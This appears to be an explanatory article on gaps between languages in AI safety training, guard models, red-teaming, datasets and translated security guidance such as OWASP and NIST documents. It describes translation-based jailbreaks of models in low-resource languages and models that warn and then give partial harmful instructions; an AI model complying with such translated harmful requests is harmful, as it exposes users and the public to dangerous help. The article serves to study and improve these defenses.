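# Language gaps in AI safety guidance and in AI safety defenses

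## How AI safety defenses and guidance work, and where language enters

A language gap in AI safety is a difference between languages in how much safety work exists or how well safeguards perform. Developers add safeguards to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so that the models refuse dangerous requests and do not give harmful advice. They do most of this work in English, but their users write in many other languages. Google trained Gemma 4, a family of models from 2026, on text in more than 140 languages and lists support for more than 35. According to Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page for developers, Claude covers "most world languages" that use standard characters.

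Besides the safeguards, there is practitioner guidance, written for people who build, deploy or secure AI systems. It covers the risks and what to do about them, and most of it is in English too.

### One request in Swahili

Swahili, or Kiswahili, is a national and official language of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and people also use it in Rwanda, Burundi and parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an account of joint tests of AI agents, notes its role in health, education and banking. Suppose a health service in Tanzania runs a chat assistant, and a user asks it in Swahili at what dose a common medicine becomes dangerous. The user might be a parent who has just found an open bottle, or someone who means harm. To treat the two differently, the system has to understand both the question and the rest of what the user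 wrote.

How well it does so depends first on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Languages are unevenly represented in that collection. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but little presence online.

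Language now has a small effect on general ability in the strongest models and a larger one in cheaper models. Anthropic publishes scores on Global-MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning available in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's own English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, a West African language, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% and 87.0%. A health service on a tight budget may well pick the smaller model. None of these figures measures safety, and a model that reads Swahili well can both spot a harmful request and carry it out competently.

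Pretraining alone does little to make a model refuse requests, so developers add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful ones. In a common version, people write example answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred kind. This takes large sets of labelled examples and many paid annotators. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, points out that most languages, unlike English, lack these resources.

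For Swahili, a developer therefore relies heavily on cross-lingual transfer, the carrying over of behavior learned in one language to another. A model that has learned to refuse requests for poisons in English may also refuse them in Swahili if it represents the two requests similarly internally. The transfer is often only partial. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed a 2024 study in which safety training mainly helped languages that were well covered in pretraining. They also point to tokenization, the cutting of text into short pieces before a model processes it. In languages with complex word forms, this often leaves fragments that carry little meaning, which makes refusals less reliable.

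Few developers report doing safety work in several languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a report on the system. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Other developers may have done such work without reporting it. Published research also concentrates on English, which is the subject of nearly ten times as many safety papers as Chinese, the next most studied language.

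The health service may also run a guard model, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. It can check the user's question before it reaches the main model, and the main model's answer before it reaches the user. It may let a harmful exchange through, or it may block the worried parent, an error known as over-blocking. A guard model is usually a language model itself, with its own pretraining and labelled examples, so everything said above about Swahili also applies to it.

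That matters because developers count on layers to make up for each other's faults. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual layers as refusal training, then filters on inputs and outputs, then tracking after release. The standard comparison is to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which each hole is covered by the next slice. This works only if the holes fall in different places. If the main model and the guard model were both trained to recognize harm mostly from English, they are likely to miss the same harmful request in Swahili, and staff who cannot read Swahili will have trouble spotting the miss in the logs.

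### Testing before release

Before release, developers look for such faults by red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. A common measure is the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing:

unsafe response rate = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests sent

Suppose testers send 200 harmful requests in Swahili and the model answers 30 of them, or 15%. They can measure this rate only if someone decides to test in Swahili. Yong and colleagues observe that red-teaming mostly covers the languages in which developers fine-tuned the model (trained it further after pretraining). This leaves the languages in which the model has had the least safety training largely unchecked.

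Testing in many languages does not help much if the developer publishes only an average. Yong and colleagues reworked an earlier test of four models across ten languages, scored for harmlessness out of 100. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6, but scored 62.6 in its worst language, while Google's PaLM-2 scored 70.1 in its own worst language. A buyer who went by the average would have chosen ChatGPT, even though PaLM-2 might have been better for speakers of the lowest-scoring language. These models are long out of date, but any average over languages can hide a low score in the same way.

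Testers then have to grade the answers. There can be thousands, too many for people to read, so testers often use a model judge, a language model that grades whether another model's answer is safe. The judge also has to be able to read Swahili, and it needs rules for garbled or off-topic replies, which a model that barely understands a language may give to a harmful request. Nobody could use such a reply to do harm, so a judge without those rules would grade it as safe.

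*AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusals in African languages, uses grading rules that prevent a model from scoring well by failing to understand or by refusing everything. Its judge grades safety and language quality separately, and is instructed to give no credit for an answer that avoids harm only because it is incoherent, unrelated or unfinished. The answer must show that the model understood the specific problem, so a vague remark that something could be dangerous is not enough. An unjustified refusal of a harmless request lowers the safety grade.

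Human graders still check the model judge's grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes joint government testing in which human annotators and a model judge both graded refusals, and the human verdict stood where they disagreed. Some answers would have been hard for any grader, because in Swahili and four other languages models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

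### The team that deploys the system

The health service's staff chose a model that someone else had trained, wrote the instructions that steer it, decided whether to pay for a guard model and perhaps ran some tests of their own. They depend on published guidance for all of this, so it matters whether they can comfortably read the language it is written in and whether it states that Swahili needs separate attention.

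Anthropic's page advises deployers to test the languages they intend to use, name the response language explicitly, submit text in its native script and keep cultural context in mind. This advice is useful for answer quality, but a team could follow all of it and confirm that the assistant writes good Swahili without learning whether it refuses the same requests in Swahili as in English.

### Many speakers, few resources

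Researchers sort languages by resources, meaning the digital material available for building language technology. The most cited classification comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (NLP is natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language). The paper sorts languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and labelled data each has. It measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data, which people have annotated for some task, by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

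| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 0.3 billion | Swahili, Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | Plenty of text online, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
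| 4 | Text comparable to class 5, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Large amounts of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. Classes 0 to 2 fit that description. Languages with fairly similar numbers of speakers can have very different resources. Joshi and colleagues put Dutch at about 29 million native speakers and Somali at about 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The catalogues held 69 items with Dutch data and two with Somali data.

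The pattern persisted six years later, when Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million in West Africa. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models (both on logarithmic scales). Official backing seems to matter a good deal, since nearly all the languages at the top of the ranking are official languages of states or international bodies. The count shows where developers have put effort, but it doesn't measure the quality of the models.

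Resource class is at best a rough guide to safety. In the joint government tests, Swahili was among the languages where safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, which means trying to get a model to drop those safeguards. At least one of the two models tested gave acceptable responses only about half the time. But Japanese and Korean, which are in classes 5 and 4, did about as badly. The two models also differed from each other in Swahili by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the category of harm. Both developers faced the same shortage of Swahili data, so a gap that wide must be partly due to what each developer did.

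### Who bears the risk

Weak safeguards in a language harm its speakers, most of whom are not trying to bypass them. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Hausa, a major language of West Africa, in which an OpenAI model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Someone who asks about such a product in good faith has no reason to suspect that an English speaker would have received a better answer.

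The other group affected is everyone else, because an attacker can use a translation tool to exploit a weakness in a language they don't speak. In 2023, researchers got harmful answers from GPT-4 to 79% of test requests by translating them into low-resource languages. Translation tools have since become easier to access. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in June 2026* (2026) describes live speech translation that detects more than 70 languages and is coming to the company's ordinary translation app. The stakes have also risen. According to the second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), three leading developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models might help someone create biological weapons. Such safeguards protect people everywhere only if they work in every language the models understand.

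The two groups' interests can conflict. A developer could block attacks translated into Swahili by having its model refuse all sensitive requests in that language. This would make the public safer, but the parent with the open medicine bottle would get no help.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People often conflate three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether guidance is available in Swahili, which a publisher's list of translations settles. The second is whether guidance in any language warns that safeguards may weaken outside English, which requires reading the document. The third is whether the defenses work when someone writes in Swahili, which requires experiments.

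The answers can combine in any way. If a security manual never mentions language, a faithful Swahili translation would still leave the Tanzanian team unaware of the problem. An English manual with a clear warning would serve them better, provided someone on the team reads English. A model may reliably refuse harmful requests in a language for which no guidance exists, because its safety training happened to transfer.

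Missing guidance may partly explain why defenses are weak in some languages, since a team that hasn't been warned is less likely to test. But a shortage of text, money and trained people can hold back both translated guidance and safety data, so the two would tend to be missing together even if neither affected the other. To separate these explanations, someone would have to supply guidance in a language that lacked it and then measure whether systems deployed in that language became safer.

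## Safety research and training data: a survey of nearly 300 papers

Yong and colleagues wanted to count how much safety research exists for each language. They collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, published from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology. They labelled each paper by hand for its topic, the languages it covered and whether it named those languages. When a paper did not name its languages, they looked up the datasets it had used. They discarded about 28% of the papers because they were unrelated to the safety of language models.

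To check the labels, four pairs of annotators each labelled a shared set of 20 papers. For most labels the survey reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pairs of annotators averaged 0.83 on a paper's topic, 0.81 on whether it covered any language besides English, and 0.80 on whether it named its languages. For the lists of languages, the survey used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of languages on both annotators' lists divided by the number on at least one list. The average was 0.96. If about a fifth of the papers cover another language, a kappa of 0.81 means that two annotators disagreed on roughly one paper in fifteen. These scores are all good, but the topic labels are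 less reliable because agreement on them varied a good deal from pair to pair.

The yearly counts after the discards look like this:

| Year | English only | Another language, or several | Share not English-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

The difference between the two groups grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, which Yong and colleagues describe as a widening gap. The gap did widen in absolute numbers, but the share of papers that looked beyond English barely moved between 2023 and 2024, and the 2020 share comes from only seven papers. Yong and colleagues also describe the growth as disproportionately concentrated in English-only research, but their counts don't support this. The number of papers grew about twentyfold from 2020 to 2024, and English-only papers made up 77%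 of that increase, close to their 78% share of all the papers.

The ratio of about one Chinese paper to ten English ones overstates the attention Chinese gets, because researchers mostly study English on its own, while Chinese, Arabic and Spanish appear mainly in papers that compare many languages. Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. A paper that broad can give a score for Afrikaans, but it is unlikely to examine what harmful requests in Afrikaans look like. The imbalance is largest in work on jailbreaking and on alignment (training models to behave as intended), and almost no multilingual work covers privacy or policy.

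Just over half of the English-only papers (50.6%) do not state which language they studied, while every paper on another language, or on several, does. The omission may lead readers to assume that a defense tested only in English works in general. Yong and colleagues propose that ACL publish the language information that authors already enter in a form when they submit a paper. This would show readers which languages researchers had tested, but it would not produce new research in languages such as Swahili.

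### Which way the method leans

Yong and colleagues chose ACL because they consider its venues more linguistically diverse than large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. If they are right, the survey understates the gap, because a wider count would find an even larger share of English-only work. The survey misses some well-known multilingual studies published elsewhere, including the 2023 test of GPT-4 with translated requests, but the machine learning conferences presumably also published a great deal of English-only safety work.

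The keyword filter probably errs in the opposite direction. Many papers on less-studied languages deal with hate speech, offensive posts or false news, and may never use the word "safety". Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) decided against a keyword search for *SafetyPrompts*, their review of open safety datasets, partly because such searches miss collections of toxic conversations and tests for bias that are highly relevant to safety. The filter also misses English papers on toxicity and bias, so the net effect is uncertain. It is likely to be small for jailbreaking and refusals, where authors in any language tend to mention safety explicitly.

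The survey also misses research published in other languages. ACL venues publish almost entirely in English, so the survey leaves out studies of Chinese models written in Chinese for Chinese journals, and similar work in Japanese and Korean. This makes the gap look larger than it is, probably most of all for countries with big research communities and journals of their own. Lemofouet and colleagues searched three large databases but also covered only studies in English, and they acknowledge that locally published work may be missing. Neither review estimates how much it missed.

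The survey also stops at the end of 2024. A later review by Lemofouet and colleagues selected 50 studies from about 1,500 records, and many of the 50 date from 2025 and 2026. These newer studies include safety tests for Kazakh, Indonesian, several South Asian languages and several West African ones, so some languages that hardly appeared in the survey now have at least one dedicated test. The review can't show whether the English share has fallen, because it excluded English-only work. Yong and colleagues have published their labels, so someone could extend the same count to 2026.

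### Few datasets, and fewer for training

A count of datasets gives almost the same English share as the count of papers. Röttger and colleagues began with 44 open safety datasets they already knew, added 51 after asking for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, and found another 49 by following citations. The resulting 144 datasets were published between June 2018 and December 2024, and 113 of them (78.5%) are in English only. The agreement is reassuring because the two counts used very different methods. But it is not fully independent evidence, because people who answer an English-language call for datasets are likely to know mostly English ones.

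Ten of the remaining datasets are only in Chinese. Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish have one each, and no dataset is only in Japanese. The other 16 combine English with at least one more language. One of these covers 106 languages, but its test cases were machine-translated from English. Without that dataset, the collection covers 31 languages.

Most of these datasets (112 of 144) were built for evaluation, and just six contain examples of good conversations made specifically for training. A developer who discovers that a model answers harmful requests in Swahili needs examples of Swahili requests with suitable refusals, which a test set does not supply. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also found only a few articles on multilingual training datasets. Large developers also have private data, so the shortage of public data affects smaller developers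 and university researchers most.

### How much comes from English

Lemofouet and colleagues report that translation is still the main way to make safety datasets for low-resource languages. It is also common for languages with far more resources. According to *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safeguards for Taiwan, developers made many Chinese and multilingual datasets from English sources by translating or adapting them, or by using a model to generate new examples. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) found that existing multilingual tests either left out Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers, or included it only through automatic translation.

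The main attraction of adapting English data is its lower cost. *CultureGuard* (2025), by researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, attributes the shortage of non-English data to the expense of collecting labelled examples that fit each culture. The researchers translated one English dataset into eight other languages and adapted it to each culture, producing 386,661 samples in nine languages, which they used to train a guard model.

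Current language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, which complicates the translation of safety data. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a workaround used in a Hindi project. The researchers used a guard model to pick out the unsafe examples, about 5% of their data, and sent those to Google's conventional translation service, which does not refuse. A language model translated the rest. The examples meant to teach refusal were therefore not translated by the method the researchers preferred for everything else. Lemofouet and colleagues report that in this project, 40,000 translated examples that had passed a quality filter did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

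No review gives the overall share of non-English safety data that comes from English, but Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, traced how the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets were made. They examined 25 such parts, including one retest of an older dataset. In 13, people had originally written the text in that language. The other 12 consisted mostly of translated, culturally adapted or machine-generated text.

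Half native sounds respectable until one looks at what the native text is about:

| Type of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translation only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted translation only | Native and translated |
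| Misinformation | Translated or machine-generated only | Native | Translated only |

Of the five native Hausa datasets, one was never released, another has no labels for harm, and a third is of unstated size and available only on request. The other two consist of 6,644 tweets labelled for hate and abuse, and 14 test prompts by a single author. Onuoha and colleagues found no Hausa data on self-harm. This is a serious gap for a health service, because people often talk about suicide indirectly, in phrases particular to their language.

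Differences in money and available text don't fully explain the gaps in safety data. French has far more of both than Swahili but no native data on misinformation, while Swahili has some because researchers studied false claims around an election. French also relies on translation for volume. The only native French set built for red-teaming has about 900 prompts, while a single translated benchmark has roughly 15,000. Onuoha and colleagues covered only three languages and had one person assess each, so their severity ratings are best taken as informed judgments, though the origins of the texts are easier to verify.

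For some harms, translation probably doesn't matter much. A request for instructions to make a poison means the same thing in Hausa as in English if the translation is good, but some translations are poor. One project that Onuoha and colleagues examined used the same machine translation for Hausa and Swahili and set 70 as the lowest acceptable quality score. The project released both its Swahili policy documents, which scored 93.3, and its Hausa ones, which fell below the minimum at 66.4.

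Even a perfect translation cannot add harms that were missing from the English original. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which some people in South-East Asia use as an insult for Asians they regard as having adopted Western values. Someone who writes test prompts in English for an American audience is unlikely to think of it. *ThaiSafetyBench* (2026) similarly describes the Thai prompts in MultiJail, a widely used test that native speakers translated with care, as accurate translations that overlook Thai culture.

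Yong and colleagues suggest that models could generate the missing examples by following written principles about local harms. Linguists and anthropologists would help write the principles, and native speakers would check them. This would address the cultural problem more directly than translation does. But the model must already write the language well, so the method suits Thai or Korean better than the languages with the least data.

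### What developers disclose

Private data and testing could make up for thin public resources, but the main public evidence of whether they do is what developers choose to report. The survey checked 24 system reports, and only five described multilingual safety work. Even reports that describe such work may cover few languages. Meta's Llama 3 report gave red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource, and other developers later adapted the model to languages outside that list, such as Indonesian.

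Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, is a more recent example. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All seven languages are in the top two of the six resource classes described earlier, so none is low-resource. It also sent harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the same languages to measure over-blocking.

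| Setting | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, as developers access it | 94.67% | 0% |
| Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The unsafe response rate was therefore about 5.3% for the model alone and 0.5% on Claude.ai. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt, the text a deployer gives a model before any user writes to it. Anthropic also graded strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included some procedural detail. Neither test included the further safeguards Anthropic applies in production.

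The first row is more relevant to the Tanzanian health service from the earlier example, because its staff would build on the bare model and write their own system prompt. The difference between the rows suggests that good safety instructions are well worth writing, but this test doesn't show whether they work as well in Swahili. Anthropic reported general ability scores for Swahili, but its harmful-request test left Swahili out and gave one combined figure for the seven languages it covered.

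One company's card is not enough to update the survey's count of five. It also describes an older model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor in November. But the card does show that a developer can test safety in several languages and publish the result while still leaving out most of its users' languages.

### Averages and the worst language

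A combined figure does set some limit on how bad the worst tested language can be. Suppose testers send the same number of requests in each of *n* languages and the average harmless rate is *A* percent. The lowest possible score for any one language is the score it would have if every failure had occurred there:

lowest possible score = 100 − *n* × (100 − *A*)

If seven languages average 99.53%, none can score below 96.7%. The model alone averages 94.67%, so one language could in principle score as low as 62.7%. These are the lowest possible scores, which would occur only if all the failures fell in one language, and nothing in the card suggests that they did. An average is less informative about each language when it covers more of them. Across 42 languages, an average of 99.53% would be compatible with a score of about 80% in one of them.

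The old harmlessness scores that Yong and colleagues reworked show how much the two measures can differ. The table gives these scores in more detail for five of the ten languages, but the averages use every language with a score.

| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Bengali | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 90.8 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.6 | 85.56 | 62.6 |
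| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 70.1 | 78.1 | 82.17 | 70.1 |
| Llama-2 | 85.4 | – | 63.5 | 71.0 | – | 77.53 | 63.5 |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 43.4 | 36.8 | 60.2 | 18.4 | 69.32 | 18.4 |

Someone who tested Vicuna only in English would have seen a score of 94.0 and could not have guessed its score in Bengali. PaLM-2, by contrast, did worst in Japanese, even though Japanese is a high-resource language.

The average in the Llama-2 row covers only eight languages because it has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, two of Vicuna's three worst languages. Vicuna is eight points behind Llama-2 over all the available scores, but slightly ahead, with an average of 78.9, over the eight languages they share. Missing scores can make a model look safer by leaving out languages where it might have failed.

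Yong and colleagues recommend that researchers report the lowest score alongside the average. This would have revealed Vicuna's weakness, but on its own it gives developers a reason to test fewer languages. A developer that tests 40 languages is more likely to find one with a low score than a developer that tests seven, so the more thorough company could look worse. The lowest score is also sensitive to chance when testers send few requests per language. Publishing every language's score, with the number of requests behind it, addresses both problems and takes little extra work once the tests are done. Yong and colleagues also ask for an explicit disclaimer for languages in which a developer has done no safety training, so that speakers know the risk before they rely on the model.

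## Security guidance: the OWASP list and the NIST framework in translation

A list of ten security risks from OWASP and a risk management framework from NIST, a US government agency, are two of the best-known sources of advice for a team like the one at the Tanzanian health service. Both documents first appeared in English, and both publishers have encouraged translations.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that has published free information on software security for more than 20 years. In May 2023 a small group of researchers and security specialists started an OWASP project to list the worst risks in applications built on large language models. By early 2024, according to OWASP, the project had more than 600 contributing experts from over 18 countries. They are volunteers and publish under open licences, so others are free to translate their work.

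The 2025 edition lists prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, the supply chain, poisoned data and models, improper handling of outputs, excessive agency, leaked system prompts, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (numerical forms of text that a system can search), misinformation, and unbounded consumption of computing resources. The first, prompt injection, is input that changes a model's behavior in ways the deployer did not intend. OWASP treats jailbreaking as one form of it. Many of the other risks have little to do with the language users write in. If the Tanzanian team gives its assistant access to every patient record, the risk is much the same whether users write in Swahili or English.

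### How volunteers translate the list

For the 2025 edition, OWASP set out a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The project's localization lead opens a branch on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A branch is a parallel copy that people can edit without disturbing the published text. It gets a folder for the new language, which holds copies of the English files.
2. Translators work through the files in Markdown, a simple text format.
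3. Once they have translated everything, independent reviewers check each file.
4. The localization lead goes through the whole text line by line before merging it into the main project.
5. The lead produces draft PDFs and checks them for faults.
6. The project produces the final PDFs, merges all the files and announces the translation.

The independent review is the most useful safeguard because the reviewers know the language and did not write the translation. The line-by-line check is harder to judge because one person, Talesh Seeparsan, leads localization for every language. Nobody is likely to read Korean, Greek, Hindi and Vietnamese equally well, so this check presumably catches missing passages and broken formatting more reliably than wrong meanings.

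Seeparsan also sets up a chat channel for each language, helps find translators and reviewers, and makes sure the PDF software can handle the script, all of which is a lot of work for one volunteer.

OWASP's translations start when volunteers offer to make them. In its *Consolidated Project Roadmap*, OWASP invites anyone who wants to translate or review to join a Slack channel and "raise your hand". It prefers translators who already know Markdown and GitHub, and the instructions are in English. This process favors languages with many security engineers who are comfortable working in English, and their colleagues probably need a translation least.

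### Ten languages for 2025 and none yet for 2026

The 2025 edition exists in at least ten languages besides English. OWASP's *Resources Library* lists it in Portuguese, Russian, Korean, Greek, Hindi, Japanese and Vietnamese, and its *Whitepapers/Guides* page adds Spanish, German and Chinese (Simplified and Traditional). None of these is a low-resource language. Swahili is missing, though it has several times as many speakers as Greek. OWASP has also mentioned French and Persian translations, but it was describing all of its research, and the French item in its library is a governance checklist.

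Some translations appeared more than six months after the English text. The cover of the Korean edition (OWASP, 2025) dates the English text to 18 November 2024 and the Korean to 10 June 2025, 204 days later. OWASP posted the Japanese edition on 22 July 2025, after 246 days. The library lists its newest items first, which gives rough dates for the other translations. Spanish came first, followed by German, the two Chinese versions, Portuguese and Russian, all before Korean. Greek and Hindi came between Korean and Japanese, and Vietnamese came after Japanese.

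Whether such a delay matters depends on how long an edition stays current. OWASP (2026) posted the next English edition on 3 August 2026, 623 days after the previous one. The share of that period in which readers of a translation had the current list is:

share of time current = 1 − (translation delay ÷ lifetime of the edition)

By this measure, an up-to-date list was available in Korean about 67% of the time and in Japanese about 61%.

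On 5 December 2026, four months after the English release, OWASP's project page listed no translation of the 2026 edition. The newest translation there was the Vietnamese version of the 2025 edition. If the volunteers work at the same pace as last time, a Korean version will arrive in late February 2027 and a Japanese one in early April. Until then, readers of the translations have the old rankings and miss whatever the new edition added from the thousands of real incidents it drew on.

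The gap is wider for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email or changing files. OWASP released a separate list of ten risks for agents on 10 December 2025. On 2 December 2026, the newest part of OWASP's *Resources Library* still showed that list only in English. Volunteers may be drafting translations, but for now a Korean or Brazilian team deploying agents has to use the English text or translate it.

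Translations can appear without a long delay. OWASP also publishes a governance checklist for managers introducing language models. The Japanese version, OWASP's *LLM AI サイバーセキュリティとガバナンスのチェックリスト* (2024), is dated 10 April 2024, the same day as version 1.1 of the English. The translators must have worked alongside the English authors, or at least from an advance text. The French version in OWASP's library is a translation of version 1.0, which OWASP replaced within two months. A project that starts translating only after the English release and has no plan for updates will tend to produce translations of outdated versions, as happened with the French checklist.

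An OWASP PDF in Korean, marked as work in progress, has the date 2 April 2025 in its file name. The final version came 69 days later, so about a third of the total Korean delay came after the text was far enough along to lay out as a document.

Other organizations sometimes publish summaries before an official translation is available. In March 2025 a Colombian university published a Spanish bulletin, UNAD (2025), that aims to explain each of OWASP's ten risks with examples and basic countermeasures. The security company Trend Micro, which sponsors the OWASP project, published a Japanese summary, *「OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications」2025年版のリスク概説* (2025), on 22 May 2025, two months before the official Japanese edition. A count of official translations therefore understates what people can read in Spanish or Japanese. These summaries are shorter than the original, though, and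 a vendor's interest in selling its products may influence what it writes. Like the official translations, they also depend on a local security industry with people who read English.

### Two translations of the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a public agency with a budget, so it doesn't have to wait for volunteers. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released on 26 January 2023, is voluntary and much more general than OWASP's list. It divides an organization's work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (establish how people will use a system and what could go wrong), measure, and manage.

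Nine months later two members of the US Congress asked NIST to translate it. House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to NIST Urging the Translation of the NIST AI Risk Management* (2023) bears the date 17 October 2023 and came from Senator Ben Ray Luján and Representative Zoe Lofgren. The full text appears in Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Lofgren Lead Letter Urging Multilingual Translation*. They gave several reasons:

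- NIST never meant the framework for the United States alone, and people abroad can't use it widely unless they can read it.
- The European Union, Mexico and many other countries were preparing their own rules, so demand for a model was high.
- Organizations outside the English-speaking world were struggling to identify and reduce risks because standards and guidelines for AI were "woefully underdeveloped".
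- NIST had done this before. With the State Department and outside organizations, it had provided dozens of translations of key cybersecurity and privacy documents, and Canada, Japan and Ukraine were among the countries that had adopted or adapted its cybersecurity guidance.

The press release accompanying the letter gave another motive for translation, advancing American leadership in AI governance. This motive probably affects the choice of languages. An agency that wants its framework to influence foreign rules has good reason to start with the languages of governments that are writing such rules, which may not be the languages whose speakers have the least guidance.

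NIST catalogued the Japanese translation of the framework, under the name of Elham Tabassi (2024), on 1 August 2024, about 18 months after the English original and nine and a half months after the letter. By January 2025 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page also offered an Arabic version. In a May 2025 fact sheet, NIST mentioned "several languages" but named only Japanese and Arabic, and asked readers to translate the framework into more. Thirteen months later, NIST's page still listed only those two.

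It isn't clear how much the letter contributed to this. Japan's government had its own interest in the American framework, and Japan's AI Safety Institute hosts the Japanese translation. The framework has far fewer translations than the dozens for cybersecurity and privacy that the letter cited as precedent, though those cover several documents and many more years.

The Japanese version took 18 months, but the delay mattered less than it would have for OWASP's list, because NIST has not replaced version 1.0 of the framework. The bigger problem is which documents have been translated. NIST also publishes a Playbook, dated 30 March 2023, with suggestions for applying the framework, and a Generative AI Profile, dated 26 July 2024, which describes the particular risks of systems such as chatbots and proposes ways to manage them. A NIST resources page last updated in February 2025 lists no translation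 of either, and no official one seems to have appeared so far. A team in Cairo can therefore read in Arabic that it should measure and manage its risks, but needs English for most of NIST's advice on how to do so with a chatbot.

### Guidance first written in other languages

A good deal of guidance is first written in languages other than English, so a count of translations from English misses it. China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in Chinese, with an English version, in September 2024. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued security recommendations for generative AI systems in French in April 2024. Its German counterpart, the BSI, published a guide to the opportunities and risks of large language models in German and English in 2023.

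Japan is the clearest case. Its government published AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, before the Japanese translation of NIST's framework existed. The guidelines have separate appendices for AI developers, AI providers and businesses that use AI. Japan also has a public AI Safety Institute. According to the institute's Japanese-language report (Japan AISI, 2025), it researches safety evaluation and develops standards and methods for it, under direction set by the Cabinet Office and the ministries. So if the 2023 letter was right that guidelines abroad were underdeveloped, that stopped being true of Japan within about six months.

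These documents can connect guidance across languages without translating all of it. NIST's *Crosswalk of Concepts* compares the American framework with the Japanese guidelines topic by topic. A Japanese company that already follows its government's guidelines can use it to see what else an American customer would expect. A crosswalk is shorter than a translation and uses terms that people in the country already know. However, it only works where a government has written its own guidelines, and NIST warns that "No differences noted" means only that the comparison found no major conceptual differences.

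The International AI Safety Report is reportedly available in all six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. NIST's framework is officially available in fewer languages. But the report reviews scientific evidence for policymakers, and a team securing a chat assistant would find little practical guidance in it.

| Document | Original language and date | Other languages and dates |
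|---|---|---|
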